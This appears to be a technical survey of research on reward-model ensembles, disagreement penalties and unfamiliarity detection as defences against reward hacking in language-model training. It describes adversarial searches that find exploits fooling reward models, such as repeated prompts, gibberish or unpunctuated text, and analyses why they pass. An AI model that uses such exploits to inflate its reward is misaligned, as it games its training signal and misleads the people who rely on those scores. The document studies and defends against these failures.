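The threshold T is the target's average score for the untrained policy's responses to the same prompt. The weight κ was 8, 10 or 12.

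Bukharin and colleagues maximized R₁ − κR₂, where R₁ is the target model's score and R₂ is the second model's. They decided against the simpler objective of maximizing disagreement itself, which for two models is |R₁ − R₂| / √2, because both models might score a response highly and differ only on how highly, and such a response need not be bad. When κ is 10, lowering R₂ by one point increases their objective as much as raising R₁ by ten, so the search favors responses that the second model scores low. They then kept only responses that passed the threshold and whose value of R₁ − κR₂ was at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.

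They made most of their measurements in a simulated setup. They used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model to relabel HelpSteer2-Preference, a public preference dataset, and trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the new labels. The two models differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data, so they form the smallest possible finetune ensemble. The searching policy started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

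### Disagreement and quality

The correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.05 on ordinary responses from the untrained policy and −0.70 on responses from the search. The target's scores would not have separated the two groups, because they were similar for both. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative about quality when it is high but provides little information when it is low, so penalizing it directly during training may add noise.

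The first correlation is weaker evidence against using disagreement than it looks, because it relates disagreement to quality, whereas Gleave and Irving's 0.36 related it to error. The true reward cancels out of R₁ − R₂, which leaves only the difference between the two models' errors. A good response that one model underrates by two points produces as much disagreement as a bad response that one model overrates by two points. Disagreement could therefore predict the size of errors very well and still have no correlation with quality. The first correlation also covers all ordinary responses, but a penalty matters mostly for high-scoring ones, where large individual errors are more often overestimates.

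The search removes this symmetry. Every response it keeps has an above-average score from the target, so a wide gap usually means that the second model's score is very low. If the target's scores vary much less than the second model's, R₁ − R₂ grows only when R₂ falls, and its correlation with gold reward is that of R₂ with the sign reversed. A correlation of −0.70 would then mean that R₂ correlates with gold reward at about 0.70 on these responses, which would be unremarkable for a reward model trained on gold labels.

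It is hard to tell how much disagreement adds to the second model's score, because Bukharin and colleagues use one symbol for both the symmetric standard deviation and the weighted difference R₁ − κR₂, and they report the two correlations under that symbol. The weighted difference is mostly the negative of the second model's score. Suppose that on ordinary responses each model's score has a correlation of 0.7 with gold reward and 0.8 with the other model's score. With κ = 10, the weighted difference would have a correlation of −0.68 with gold reward, while the unweighted difference would have none. The reported −0.05 is therefore probably for the symmetric measure, but the −0.70 could be for either. Bukharin and colleagues do not report the correlation between the second model's score alone and gold reward. Comparing that correlation with the −0.70 would show whether the target model's score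 contributes anything.

Errors on ordinary samples poorly predict the errors that a search finds. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* derives an upper bound on how far a selected response's score exceeds its quality on average. The bound grows with √log K for a search through K candidates. It also covers searches that learn from earlier scores, but only if the errors stay within the same limits given everything the search has seen. A policy trained on the scores can violate that condition.

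### What the search selects

Four invented responses show how the objective works. The threshold T is zero.

| Response | True reward | Target's score | Second model's score | R₁ − R₂ | R₁ − 10R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nonsense that only the target overrates | −3 | 1 | −3 | 4 | 31 |
| B: decent answer that the target overrates | 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| C: nonsense that both overrate | −3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −9 |
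| D: nonsense that neither overrates | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 36 |

With equal weights, the search ranks B first, a decent answer on which the reward models disagree most. With a weight of 10, it ranks A first. Without the threshold, it would rank D first, even though no reward model overrates D.

The ablation in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, fits this pattern. It uses a strict test. A response passes if the target scores it above the average ordinary response and its gold score is more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Bukharin and colleagues describe this as the bottom 5%, although for normally distributed scores it is the bottom 2.5%. The results on the training prompts were:

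| Version of the search | Responses passing the strict test |
|---|---|
| Full method | 92.91% |
| Without the final filter | 73.27% |
| With equal weights | 16.41% |
| Without the threshold on the target's score | 0% |

They do not say whether each row removes only one component or also keeps the removals from the rows above. If the removals accumulate, the equal-weights search should be compared with 73.27%, which is still more than four times as high.

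The equal-weights search also looked for responses that the target model scored above average and on which the two models disagreed. More than four fifths of the responses it found were not bad enough to pass the strict test, so a high score combined with high disagreement alone did not mean low quality. To find poor responses, the search also needed a low score from the second model, which is a measure of quality rather than uncertainty.

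Searching for disagreement still helped. Bukharin and colleagues also optimized a policy against the target alone for 150 steps, three times the number that gave the best results. Only 2.85% of its responses passed the strict test, about a sixth of the rate for the equal-weights search.

### Ordinary overoptimization produces milder failures

The low rate for the overoptimized policy also limits what the search can show about reward hacking in practice. Bukharin and colleagues found that this policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. On an easier test, which requires only that the target and the gold model rank a pair of responses in opposite orders, the policy succeeded 8.31% of the time, compared with 99.31% for the full search. In an ordinary training run, much of any decline in quality may come from small losses on many responses, and the −0.70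 is not evidence that disagreement would detect those.

Even severe failures are harder to detect when they are rare. Suppose a disagreement threshold flags 80% of the responses that pass the strict test and 2.5% of all others. About 99% of its flags would be correct on the unfiltered search results, 73% of which pass, but slightly less than half would be correct on the overoptimized policy's responses. Bukharin and colleagues do not report how much disagreement that policy's worst responses caused, so the real detection rate could be much lower than 80%.

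### Errors that the search cannot find

Response C in the example scores worse than any other under the weighted objective and ties for last under equal weights. This is a general property of the method. With each score written as the sum of the true reward r*, the shared error b and an individual error e, the weighted objective is

R₁ − κR₂ = (1 − κ)(r* + b) + e₁ − κe₂,

or −9(r* + b) + e₁ − 10e₂ when κ is 10. The search gains nine points for each point by which it lowers the true reward, which explains why it finds bad responses. But it also loses nine points for each point by which both models overrate a response. Since a bad response must still get past the threshold, what remains is a large individual error by the target. The search thus discards exploits that both models reward, and the −0.70 comes from a set of responses without them.

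This selection effect makes the success rate a misleading estimate of how well disagreement detects exploits. A search that succeeds 93% of the time may cover only a small part of the target's errors. If both models shared nine tenths of the exploits open to a policy, all the search's results could still come from the other tenth. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss adversarial responses if all the reward models wrongly predict that they are good, and they call for more robust ways to detect out-of-distribution responses.

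The last term of the formula creates a different risk, because the search could also collect good responses that the second model underrates. That rarely happened in the simulated setup. Bukharin and colleagues took prompts that the policy had not seen in training, generated four responses to each, and kept the one with the highest disagreement. All the responses they kept passed the strict test.

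### Three large reward models

The 8-billion-parameter reward models shared a starting point and a dataset. Bukharin and colleagues also searched for errors in three models that ranked near the top of RewardBench at the time, using a different reward model as the second model. The second model was Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward for two of the targets, and an unpublished NVIDIA model when Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward was the target. Four annotators, who did not know which method had produced which response, compared 50 pairs per method. The figures are the percentages of pairs in which the target and the judge preferred different responses.

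| Target | Search, human judges | Search, DeepSeek-R1 | Search, Llama 405B | Overoptimized policy, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The margins of error are wide, with standard errors of 5 to 6 points for the two Nemotron models under human judgement, but the search clearly did better than ordinary overoptimization against all three models. Large reward models made by professional teams therefore had serious errors that at least one other reward model did not share.

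The 24% from Llama 405B stands out. This may be partly because a language-model judge's preference counted only if it was the same in both orders of presentation, so an inconsistent verdict counted as a failed attack. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the judges may also have been fooled. In that case, the target and Llama 405B shared errors that the human annotators did not make, and using Llama 405B as the second model would have hidden many of these exploits.

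Each target model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model rewarded some long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter one rewarded text without punctuation. When Bukharin and colleagues tested the responses found for one target on the others, they saw weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models.

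Some of this failure to transfer follows from how the responses were chosen. The responses found for the Skywork model and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model were ones that the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model had scored low, so they could hardly transfer to it. The other four of the six possible directions are real tests, because the receiving model was not used in the search. In one of these, responses found for the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model failed to transfer to the 340-billion-parameter one, although NVIDIA had built both. These results are good evidence that some exploits work on only one model, and that an ensemble containing the other models would have disagreed about them. They do not show that such exploits are more common than shared ones, such as padding and lists.

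### Training on the responses that the search found

A reward model can learn from these responses. Bukharin and colleagues built preference pairs in which the rejected response came from the search and the preferred one was an ordinary response that the target scored above average. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and ran the search again on it. After two rounds the search no longer succeeded. They did not check the new labels, which is reasonable only because nearly every response the search found was bad.

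With real preference data, policies tuned against the retrained 8-billion-parameter reward model kept improving on the initial policy for two to three times as many steps as policies tuned against a conventional one. The gain was mainly in stability. In the simulated setup, the best gold reward during training was only slightly higher than before. The RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0. Using more than about 1,000 of the new examples made the tuned policies worse, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect the examples were too alike. The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for conventional training.

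They compared this method with two ensemble objectives, the plain mean and the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. In the simulated setup, the retrained reward model matched or outperformed both. With real preference data, it gave the most stable training of the methods they tried. In these experiments, disagreement was more useful for finding training examples than as a penalty. One reason is that a penalty can only lower the scores of responses on which the models already differ, while a labelled example changes what the reward model has learned.

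But the comparison doesn't show that disagreement caused the gain. Another method in the same experiments, RRM, adds pairs that compare a response to the prompt with a random response to another prompt. It needs no second reward model, and Bukharin and colleagues call it quite a strong baseline. Some of the benefit may come from showing a reward model any bad responses that its original data lacked. A run with 1,000 bad responses chosen without a second model would have tested this.

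The search's failure after two rounds is also weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds. It shows only that the policy could no longer find bad responses that the retrained model scored high and the second model scored low. The search had supplied no examples of exploits that both models reward, so the new data wasn't aimed at correcting them.

### Searches without a second reward model

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), a later paper, searches for errors without relying on disagreement. To find bad responses that get high scores, Pathmanathan and Huang train a policy on preference data with the labels swapped, so that it tends to write the kind of response that annotators rejected. At each step, they choose from the policy's most likely next words, favouring those that raise the reward model's score. They also steer a well-trained policy towards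 good responses that get low scores. The search by Bukharin and colleagues excludes this second kind of error because it requires the target reward model's score to be above a threshold.

This method can in principle find errors that every member of an ensemble shares, because it doesn't use a second reward model to filter the results. It depends instead on the assumption that the policy with swapped labels writes only bad responses. Pathmanathan and Huang checked this assumption with GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, which may share some of the reward model's biases. They did not test whether the errors they found in one reward model also occurred in others.

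Pathmanathan and Huang retrained 7-billion-parameter reward models after adding variants of 5% of the original pairs, which made the dataset about 10% larger. Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs each, neither change is distinguishable from noise. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy than the original models when the researchers padded responses, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words. The retrained models did slightly worse than the originals when harmful words were in capitals.

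In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) also searched using only the target's score. They found nonsense that leading reward models score above good answers. Random text scored low, so unfamiliarity alone does not earn a high score. Neither this study nor Pathmanathan and Huang's repeated the two correlation analyses.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to exploit a frozen reward model and a second system, the auditor, to recognize the exploits. The auditor examines the reward model's internal representations, which it can do even when every other reward model would give the same score. An auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. This is encouraging because any detector trained on known exploits may miss new kinds.

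Adversarial training has the same weakness. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that current versions often fail to protect models against kinds of attack they were not trained on, and combines several versions to widen the protection. Llama policies of 3 and 8 billion parameters drifted less from their starting points when tuned against the resulting reward models, and a language-model judge preferred the responses produced by this tuning in tests with the larger policy. The smaller drift could explain part of that improvement, as it could explain part of the disagreement penalty's benefit in Coste and colleagues' experiments. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (ICML 2026) applies adversarial training to models that check each step of a solution, using an opponent that keeps producing new mistakes for the checker to learn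 from.

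## Ensembles compared with other uncertainty estimates

Training several full reward models to estimate how far a score can be trusted takes a lot of compute. *RewardUQ* compares four methods that need less, two of which are also ensembles, and finds that the choice of method matters less than the pretrained model they are built on. It tests them only on fixed preference pairs, and an estimate that is accurate on those pairs can still be wrong about the responses that optimization selects.

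### Twenty small networks on one frozen model

The simplest ensemble in *RewardUQ* has 20 members, called heads, each a two-layer network with 128 units per layer. A pretrained language model turns the prompt and response into a vector (the embedding), and every head computes its score from that embedding. Training changes only the heads, so if the embedding lacks the information that separates a good response from a bad one, no head can recover it.

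Heads trained on the same pairs tend to become alike. To keep them diverse, the training loss penalises the squared distance between each head's weights and their random starting values. It also includes the centring term that Eisenstein and colleagues introduced to remove arbitrary offsets.

A single weight shows what the pull towards the starting values does. Suppose the preference data favour the value ŵ with strength h, and the penalty favours a head's starting value w₀ with strength λ. If both terms are quadratic, the head settles at

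w = (hŵ + λw₀) / (h + λ).

All heads have the same ŵ, so the standard deviation of w across heads is λ/(h + λ) times that of the starting values. The standard deviation stays at its initial size if the data do not constrain the weight at all, and shrinks to 1% of that size if h is 99 times λ. So disagreement measures how weakly the data constrain the weight. If biased annotators shift ŵ, all heads shift by the same amount and the disagreement does not change.

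*RewardUQ* used about 1,000 held-out pairs to tune the strength of the pull towards the starting weights and of the centring term. The best setting had no pull for two of the ten base models. It had no centring for three others, although the paper describes centring as crucial. The two results without the pull are weak evidence against it, because the pull matters most where the training data don't determine the weights, and held-out pairs from the same dataset rarely test that.

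### Three alternatives

The other methods in the comparison are:

- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, each with its own output layer, which adapt all layers of the pretrained model
- a policy tuned by direct preference optimization, whose implied rewards vary when random parts of its last embedding are switched off (Monte Carlo dropout)
- a single linear output layer on the frozen embedding, with a Bayesian formula for its uncertainty.

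For a response with embedding z, the Bayesian uncertainty is

u = √( zᵀ H⁻¹ z ), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, and λ sets the width of the prior. Swapping the two responses in every pair leaves H unchanged, so if annotators had made the opposite choice every time, the scores would reverse but the uncertainty about every response would be the same. The formula therefore measures distance from the training data and cannot show whether the labels were right. The full Bayesian formula gives more weight to pairs with close scores, but *RewardUQ* omits these weights to save computation.

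Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so any part of the embedding that depends only on the prompt cancels in z⁺ − z⁻. Like the arbitrary offset, that part doesn't affect which response wins, but the training pairs never reduce the uncertainty about it. Some of u may therefore reflect the prompt rather than the response.

### How the comparison scored them

Some of the base models were Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with no special training for scoring responses. The others were Skywork-Reward-V2 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The LoRA and dropout methods were used only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. Training was done separately on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). The final test was RewardBench.

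Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. A comparison counts as confident only if the intervals around the two scores do not overlap. For the head ensemble, each interval extends two standard deviations on either side of the mean score. If the standard deviation is 0.3 for both responses, their mean scores must differ by more than 1.2 points. A gap of 1.2 points corresponds to a 77% predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred.

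*RewardUQ* combines accuracy and confidence into a ranking score. If a is the accuracy, c the share of correct comparisons that are confident, and f the share of wrong comparisons that are confident, the score is

ac / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − (1 − a)f / ((1 − a) + 0.2a).

Three invented reward models show how much this score depends on accuracy:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correct and confident, as share of correct | Wrong and confident, as share of wrong | Ranking score |
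|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful intervals | 80% | 75% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Equally useful intervals | 90% | 75% | 20% | 0.66 |
| Intervals of zero width | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0.62 |

The third model has no uncertainty estimate and would never flag an error, but it still ranks above the first. A high ranking score is therefore poor evidence that a method detects errors, unless the methods being compared have similar accuracy.

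The study also measures calibration in two ways. The first is the usual average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The second uses the upper and lower bounds that the intervals imply for each probability, and measures only how far observed frequencies fall outside them. Bounds of 0 and 100% would have zero error on this second measure, so a low value shows that the bounds are not too narrow, but they may still be too wide to be informative.

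### The starting model mattered more than the method

The Bayesian layer had the highest ranking score in most settings but fell behind the head ensemble when both were trained on UltraFeedback. Model size and the choice of starting model had the largest effects. The two methods with a frozen language model did much better when that model was a Skywork reward model. With plain Qwen3, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which can adapt the language model.

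Larger models brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to their overconfidence. Most methods were reasonably well calibrated, with errors typically below 0.10 for the predictions and 0.04 for the bounds. The exception was the head ensemble, whose bounds became much less reliable on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

The Skywork models did better partly because they are more accurate, which the ranking score rewards. But they also produced more confident correct comparisons while keeping confident errors down. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier studies would have benefited from starting with a model already tuned for scoring responses.

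That advice makes disagreement less useful for revealing exploits, because heads that all start from one reward model inherit the same mistakes. The reward model that Wang and colleagues found to favour triple spaces belongs to the same Skywork series, although it is built on Llama. Held-out pairs rarely contain such oddities, so testing on them shows the benefit of a common starting model but little of this drawback.

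*RewardUQ* left out reinforcement learning because the many other variables in training would have made it hard to isolate the quality of the uncertainty estimates. The paper's rankings therefore apply to ordinary responses, and a different method might rank first on exploited ones.

### When a penalty on disagreement is justified

The theoretical paper by Hahami and colleagues, which has no experiments, asks what a policy should do with an uncertain reward. The cautious formula that links the mean, the minimum and the penalized mean has an optimistic counterpart, which drops both minus signs:

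t log( (1/K) Σ e^(r_k/t) )

For normally distributed scores with variance s², the optimistic formula adds s²/(2t) to the mean, while the cautious formula subtracts the same amount. The optimistic formula comes from a Bayesian argument in which e^(r/t) is the probability that a response with reward r is optimal, and this probability is averaged over the possible rewards.

Disagreement alone therefore doesn't justify lowering a score. Lowering it guards against the possibility that the score is too high, which makes sense when a policy may be exploiting the reward models' errors. When the aim is to collect informative new labels, adding a bonus for uncertainty can make more sense.

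Subtracting a multiple of the variance also assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed. Suppose five members score one response at 1, 1, 1, 1 and −4, and another at −1, −1, −1, −1 and 4. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. With t = 2, the penalized mean is −1 for both, but the full cautious formula gives −1.35 for the first and −0.59 for the second. The full formula penalizes a lone low score more than a lone high one, which is useful if one member's low score is the only sign of an exploit. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version for small ensembles, because five or ten scores are too few to estimate the distribution's shape well.

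The most demanding assumption is that the variance tracks the real uncertainty, and it fails when ensemble members share an error. The cautious formula assumes an adversary that can only reweight the members' scores, so it cannot introduce a score lower than all of them.

Hahami and colleagues suggest improving calibration by training on labels that record how strongly an annotator prefers one response, with a loss that preserves this information. Such labels should improve the predicted preferences, but they may not make the ensemble's variance a better estimate of error. Gleave and Irving found that variance correlated only weakly with error even though the predictions were well calibrated.

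### Accuracy when the members disagree

In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models are less accurate where they disagree. They used an ensemble of three 8-billion-parameter models and measured disagreement as the largest gap between any two models' scores. Each model learned from ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. For each attribute, it predicted a mean and a variance, and the variance represented how much human ratings differ.

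They needed ratings because a model cannot learn this variance from preference pairs. Lou and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry loss gives the variance no training signal. More precisely, training on this loss always shrinks the variance, however much annotators disagree, because the loss is a convex function of the score gap and random noise in the scores therefore raises it on average.

On 2,000 held-out prompts, Lou and colleagues discarded every pair in which either response had an uncertainty above a threshold. Accuracy was higher on the remaining pairs than on the full set, so it must have been lower on the discarded ones. They show this as a curve and don't give a figure for the difference. A small rise can correspond to a large gap between the remaining and discarded pairs. For example, if discarding a fifth of the pairs raised accuracy from 90% to 93%, accuracy on the discarded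 fifth would be 78%.

The result is limited as evidence for ensembles because filtering by a single model's predicted variance also raised accuracy. The ensemble members also started from a Skywork reward model that may already have been trained on the held-out pairs, which came from a Skywork dataset.

Lou and colleagues also compared disagreement on responses from the training data with disagreement on unfamiliar responses, which were answers to multiplication problems with random numbers. Disagreement was much higher on the multiplication answers. The three examples printed in the paper, including 21343 × 39414, all have correct answers, so a filter that discarded responses with high disagreement could have thrown out correct ones.

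In best-of-64 sampling, choosing the response with the highest average score across the three ensemble members gave a win rate of 86.4% against reference answers, compared with 85.3% when using one member. GPT-4 judged the responses to 805 prompts. The choice depended only on the average score, so the small gain does not show whether disagreement among the members works as a warning.

### Good calibration on ordinary responses, failure on selected ones

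Suppose an ensemble's intervals contain the true reward for 95% of responses, as intended, but for one response in 1,000 all members agree on a score several points too high, and these responses outscore all others. A benchmark of 3,000 pairs would include about six such responses. Even if the intervals missed the true reward on all six, overall coverage would change by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so a calibration test would not reveal the problem.

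Best-of-n returns one of these responses whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| Responses sampled | Chance that best-of-n returns an exploited response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 6.2% |
| 256 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 4,000 | 98% |

At n = 1,000, the intervals are wrong for at least 63% of the returned responses, although the ensemble has not changed. The failure is rare without optimization, but it produces high scores, so optimization selects for it. A disagreement threshold does not flag the exploited responses because the members agree closely on them.

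Reinforcement learning can also amplify failures that are too rare to appear in any benchmark. If the starting policy writes a certain kind of exploit once in a million responses, a sample of 6,000 will almost certainly contain none. A tuned policy could write it half the time at a KL divergence of about 6.2 nats from the starting policy, which is less than the 8.4 nats Coste and colleagues reached with best-of-n.

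*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives the general version for best-of-n. If u is a response's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, the returned response's rank has density nuⁿ⁻¹. At n = 64, nearly half of the returned responses come from the top 1% of scores, whereas an average over all responses gives that top 1% only 1% of the weight. A defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until n approaches 1/δ.

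They also found a real case, without using an ensemble, in which correctness fell when a reward model had more answers to choose from. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models could see the problem, none showed a statistically supported decline in correctness as n, the number of answers to choose from, grew. When they saw only the answer, the correctness of one model's choices peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at n = 256.

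Such failures were uncommon on public sets with 32 responses per prompt, and all of them involved writing code. A statistic that Gui and colleagues computed from only the top-scoring responses predicted where limiting n would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy did about as well. Average performance can therefore be a reasonable guide at moderate n, and the problem in the example above becomes serious only when n reaches the hundreds.

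Gui and colleagues also describe a failure that an ensemble might detect. If a reward model's errors vary most on bad responses, best-of-n can do worse than random choice even when the errors are normally distributed, because the highest scores go to bad responses with large positive errors. Disagreement will tend to be high on bad responses if these errors differ between members, but not if the members share them. To distinguish the two cases, one needs gold rewards for the top-scoring responses in a large sample, so that error can be compared with disagreement on those responses. Neither *RewardUQ* nor Lou and colleagues report that comparison.

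## Detecting unfamiliar responses by distance from familiar ones

Every reward model in an ensemble may give a heavily padded summary a high score, even though it is far longer than any summary in the preference data. Measuring unfamiliarity directly might catch such a response and requires only one reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, published at ICLR in 2026, Zhuohao Yu, Zhiwei Steven Wu and Adam Block tested this idea on best-of-n sampling.

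### Predicting a reward model's features

Yu, Wu and Block froze a reward model and took its internal features, the numbers that represent a prompt and response, from its tenth layer. They then trained a second, simpler network to predict these features on ordinary responses. If T(x, y) stands for the real features and P(x, y) for the predicted ones, the penalized score is

r(x, y) − λ ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

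The second network predicts well on responses like those it was trained on and worse on others, so its error measures how unfamiliar a response is. Training it requires no preference labels. This reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching situations where its predictions fail.

The ordinary responses were the policy's own answers to up to 5,000 GSM8K problems, used as a substitute for the reward model's training data. A large prediction error therefore means that a response is unusual for this policy, which is only indirect evidence about whether the reward model has learned to judge such responses.

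The second network must also not predict too accurately. Versions that copied the reward model's architecture had about half the prediction error of simpler ones, but they made the penalty less effective because they could also predict the features of unusual responses. So the size of the unfamiliarity score depends on a design choice, as does the size of an ensemble's disagreement.

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the main reward model was a small one that OpenAssistant released in 2023. The table shows the share of correct answers at the best n and then at n = 512. "Unfamiliarity alone" means choosing the response with the smallest prediction error and ignoring the reward.

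| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward with penalty | Unfamiliarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak by about 3 points. The other two rows show results for the penalty on unfamiliar prompts, since the second network had trained only on GSM8K.

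Yu, Wu and Block ran a control in which they replaced the reward model's features with those of a random, untrained network. This helps to separate the information in the penalty from the effect of giving the reward less weight. In these tests, λ was in effect the penalty's share of the total weight, from 0 (reward only) to 1 (unfamiliarity only). At n = 512 and λ = 0.8, accuracy on GSM8K was 81.0% with the real features and 74.9% with the random ones, compared with 71.2% for the reward alone. So 3.7 points of the 9.8-point gain did not require the reward model's features, and the other 6.1 points are good evidence that those features matter.

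Yu, Wu and Block dismiss ensembles as too resource-intensive and include no ensemble baseline, so their results do not show whether disagreement would have caught the same responses as the penalty. The paper's appendices compare the penalty with three other ways of sampling or selecting responses, such as random selection weighted toward higher-scoring responses. All three were less robust than the penalty, and combining them with it gave about the same stability as the penalty alone.

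### Why ignoring the reward worked best on BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, most of them not mathematical. At n = 512, accuracy on these tasks rose from 1.7% to 11.0% to 22.1% as selection gave less weight to the reward. Every method returns a random response at n = 1, and the reward model's best accuracy at any n was 17.3%, so a random response was correct at most about 17% of the time. At n = 512, selecting for familiarity was therefore more accurate than choosing at random, while selecting for reward was far less accurate.

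Yu, Wu and Block explain that the reward model's spurious preferences dominate on problems much harder than those it was trained on. They chose this model because it did better on GSM8K than two Skywork models of similar size (0.6 and 1 billion parameters). The BIG-Bench Hard result shows how badly a small reward model can fail outside its training range, but it is poor evidence that familiarity would beat a strong reward model.

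Formatting may explain much of the result. Many BIG-Bench Hard tasks are multiple choice, so even guesses should be right far more than 1.7% of the time if the scoring program can read them. Formatting may also have mattered in a GSM8K example, where the reward model's top-ranked response out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required answer format. The penalty moved that response to 996th place. In another example, it moved a short, correct response in the required format from 976th place to first. Typical responses follow the format, so a small prediction error partly indicates that the scoring program can read the answer. A simple format check might have achieved some of the same improvement.

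### The errors that the proof allows

Yu, Wu and Block also prove that the penalty helps in a simplified model. Each response consists of a familiar vector v and an unfamiliar vector w. The true reward is θ·v, and the reward model's score is θ·v + η·w. The error η·w is at most ‖η‖ ‖w‖, so subtracting a penalty of λ‖w‖ keeps the score from exceeding the true reward whenever λ is at least ‖η‖. For normally distributed responses, the advantage of best-of-n with the penalty over plain best-of-n grows at least in proportion to √log n.

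The proof assumes away the two main ways the method could fail. It assumes that the reward model scores the familiar part perfectly, so no exploit can look familiar, and that the unfamiliar part adds nothing to the true reward, so no response can be better because it is novel.

### A warning computed from the scores themselves

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested an OpenAssistant reward model on OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, the kind of data it had been trained on. They then translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish.

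| Translated | Reward model's accuracy | Detection score (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | |
| Posts only | 70.3% | 63.1% |
| Summaries only | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Both | 64.4% | 77.1% |

AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random translated example a higher unfamiliarity score than a random English one, so guessing gives 50%. LeVine and colleagues also report how many translated examples the detector misses at a fixed threshold. If they define this threshold in the usual way, so that it flags 5% of the English examples, the detector caught about 29% of the examples with translated summaries and 40% of those with everything translated.

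They also replaced, inserted or deleted random words. When they changed a few words in the summaries, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. When they changed most of the words, confidence fell too. Detection was easiest on the badly scrambled text and hardest on the lightly changed text, where the reward model was most overconfident.

Their detector does not measure distance. Because developers often keep training data private, it uses only the two scores, r₀ and r₁:

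−log(e^(r₀) + e^(r₁)).

The detector treats a pair of responses as unfamiliar when its value is high. Higher reward scores lower the value, so the detector is unsuitable for exploited responses, which have high scores by definition. If both responses score 1, the value is −1.7. If an exploit raises one score to 5, the value drops to −5.0 and the pair looks more familiar. The value also changes with the arbitrary offset in the reward model's scores.

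### Distance in the last layer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, measure distance with the embedding e from which a reward model computes its score. The uncertainty of a response is

u = b √( eᵀ M⁻¹ e ), where M = λI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ.

The sum runs over all responses in the preference data, and b sets the scale. The uncertainty is small if the training embeddings vary a lot in the direction of e. The Bayesian formula in *RewardUQ* is similar but sums over the differences within pairs. Summing over single responses can make a feature look better understood than it is. If every training response is in English, M contains plenty of data on the features that mark a text as English, but the annotators' choices don't show how much those features should affect the reward.

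To test the estimate, Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO against a reward model of the same size, without a KL penalty. They had labelled the preference data with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and flipped 30% of the labels at random. Every 10 steps, they compared the gap between proxy and gold reward with three uncertainty estimates: the last-layer formula, an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter reward models, and an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter ones.

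Zhang and colleagues present this comparison as plots, without correlation coefficients. The last-layer uncertainty rose with the gap on both dialogue and Reddit summaries. The disagreement of the 3-billion-parameter ensemble followed the gap less closely and did not rise steadily with it on summaries, even with five members. They claim an advantage only over this smaller ensemble, which had roughly as many parameters in total as the single model, and they suspect that its members were too small to learn the preferences well. One large reward model may therefore be better than three small ones for a given amount of memory, but the comparison doesn't show that distance is a better signal than disagreement.

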